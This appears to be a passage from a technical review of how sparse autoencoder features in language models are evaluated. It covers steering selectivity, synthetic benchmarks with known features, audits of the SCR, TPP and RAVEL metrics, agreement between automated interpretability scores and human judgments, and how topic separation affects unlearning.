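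Mueller and colleagues intervened on their SAEs in another way, by steering. They took the best feature for each concept value, set it to five times its highest value in training, and used a probe on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed. Selectivity is the change in the target divided by the total change in all values of other concepts. Independence is the same ratio for one concept value across features: the effect of its own feature divided by the total effect of the features for other concepts. With a correlation of only 0.1 in the training data, the averages were:

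| SAE | Pythia-70M: independence | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Gemma-2-2B: independence | Gemma-2-2B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| SSAE | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

These ratios depend on how many other concepts there are. A feature for science should leave seven other values unchanged (two voices, two tenses and three sentiments). If its selectivity is 0.29, it changes them, on average, about half as much as it changes its target. So a feature can look modular by DCI and still affect many concepts when someone uses it to steer the model.

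The explanation is that each feature had several effects of its own, not that the features interacted. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result almost exactly equalled the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case.

The size of the intervention may explain some of it. Five times the maximum is a value the feature never takes on the training sentences, whereas RAVEL uses only values that real prompts produce. Mueller and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that the features that detect a concept in the input mostly differ from those that control it in the output. Their experiment is good evidence that DCI can't replace an intervention, but weaker evidence about how selective gentler steering would be.

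### Synthetic data with known features

Researchers have also gone back to synthetic data, this time in the form of artificial activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give each of 16,384 true features a random direction in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation is a sum of about 34 of these directions. As in language, some features are far more common than others, some tend to occur together, and some depend on others, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog".

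They train SAEs with 4,096 features on this data and compute MCC from directions instead of activations, so the score is the average cosine between paired directions. Random directions would score roughly 0.15, because the closest of 16,384 candidates is always somewhat similar to any given direction. The SAEs in Chanin's later study scored between 0.56 and 0.79 on the same data.

A second score, F1, measures how reliably an SAE feature is active when its true feature is. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes trained on the true labels. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick their active features one at a time, reconstructed the activations most accurately but scored poorly on both MCC and F1, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features.

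Korznikov and colleagues found a wider gap in a test with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, the Top-K SAE, recovered 43%. This test is harder than SynthSAEBench because random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions than in 768, and the rarest features occur about once in 300,000 samples. Even when all features were equally common, another kind of SAE, BatchTopK, recovered only three of the 3,200, while the Top-K SAE recovered 99.9%.

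In both datasets, every concept is a linear direction, which may not be true of real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their dataset as a lower bound on difficulty, since an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to succeed when they don't.

Synthetic features also make it possible to test the tests. Chanin built an ideal SAE from 4,096 true features and compared it with 35 trained ones, using artificial versions of two SAEBench tests of whether an SAE separates concepts:

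- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a biased classifier, such as one that learned about professions from data in which every doctor was male. The evaluator removes the features most associated with sex and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the features that matter most for recognising one class, such as one profession, and checks whether recognition of the other classes survives.

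SCR ranked the ideal SAE below 11 of the trained ones, possibly because the test removes ten features even if the unwanted concept occupies only one, so it also removes nine that the classifier may need. At its usual setting, TPP had almost no correlation with MCC. On a real language model, both scores fell during training when the evaluator removed 500 features, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin advises against using either test.

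RAVEL did better in this audit. Its Disentangle score varied by only 0.2% between repeated runs, and it was one of seven scores out of 34 that could distinguish between similar SAEs. But Chanin couldn't check it against true features, because RAVEL needs a real language model that can answer questions about entities such as Paris.

Korznikov and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. They trained SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points, with a cosine of at least 0.8. These SAEs scored 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones. Korznikov and colleagues call the constrained SAEs random baselines, which overstates how random they were. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to that starting direction, and the encoder was unconstrained. When they fixed the directions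 completely, RAVEL scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. Random directions therefore achieved about a third to a half of the usual improvement over the floor of 0.5. Learned directions do score higher on RAVEL, but a fairly good score doesn't show that an SAE has found the right ones.

### Do people agree with the scores?

Interactive reconstruction can't test whether people understand these codes, because nobody can work with 73,728 sliders. Evaluators instead look at one feature at a time, usually with a language model in place of a person. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how the automated interpretability score works. A language model reads texts that activate a feature, writes a description of the feature, and uses it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

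A few studies have compared such scores with human judgments. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people took an intruder test, picking out the one text that did not activate a feature from a group in which the others did. Across 56 features, their accuracy correlated at 0.84 with a language model's accuracy on the same test. Human accuracy correlated at only 0.50 with detection, which, like the automated interpretability score, is based on how well a model predicts activations from a description. With 56 features, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.50 correlation is about 0.27 to 0.67. Scores based on descriptions, the most common kind, are therefore a rough guide to whether people can see what a feature's examples have in common.

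*C²R* (2026) gives a more favourable result from a different comparison. Three people repeated GPT-5-mini's procedure on 30 features, making 450 predictions each. The model's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. This shows that the model does the task much as a person would, but not that the task measures understanding.

Automated interpretability scores seem unreliable for some features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests features on newly generated texts that ought to activate them. Eight features with automated scores above 0.9 did not respond to any of the new texts, although the way the texts began may explain three of the failures. Features that responded reliably but had automated scores of 0.6 or less tended to look interpretable to the researchers.

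The largest comparison is in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which scores a feature by the similarity of the images that activate it. Workers on Mechanical Turk answered 1,000 questions comparing the images for two features. Their answers agreed with the score 55.7% of the time when the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% of the time when the difference was between 0.8 and 0.9. Guessing would give 50%. The score can distinguish a very coherent feature from an incoherent one, but people's judgments barely track small differences in score. Claims that a new SAE is slightly more interpretable usually rely on such small differences.

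The scores in these comparisons measure whether a feature's examples have something in common, which is closest to modularity. They don't measure whether the same concept also appears in other features, and none of them is MCC, DCI or RAVEL. Klotz (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, comes closer to the older metrics by matching features of image models to concepts that people have labelled, then changing one attribute of an image and checking whether the matched feature responds as expected. Larger SAEs sometimes did worse, which Klotz interprets as lower interpretability. But no users took part, so this interpretation depends on the same assumption as the older metrics, that a match with labels is enough for people to understand a feature.

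*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends more demanding experiments in which people use explanations of a model's parts to predict its behaviour on new inputs, find the cause of an error or propose a fix. Evaluators would compare some of these results with those of people who had no explanation. The review also warns that such studies are expensive, and that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but not to experts in its subject, or the reverse.

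### Separation of whole topics

Some researchers use "disentanglement" for a different quantity, the distance between a model's activations for two whole subjects. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, measure it between biology and other subjects. They average a model's final-layer activations over each Wikipedia passage, scale each average to length 1, and compare the set of vectors for biology with the set for other subjects.

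This does not involve matching dimensions to factors. Rotating all the activations would not change the distance between the two clouds, but it could sharply lower DCI disentanglement.

Wybitul and colleagues tested whether separation makes unlearning easier, meaning the removal of a model's knowledge of biology without damaging the rest. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters each. During the last part of training, biology articles could update only a small group of parameters reserved for them. This part ranged from none of the training to all of it, and lengthening it moved the clouds further apart. After the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models had lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the least separated one under two unlearning methods. Under a third method, they had lost about three quarters as much. The special training may also have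 changed other properties of the models, so separation may not account for the whole difference.
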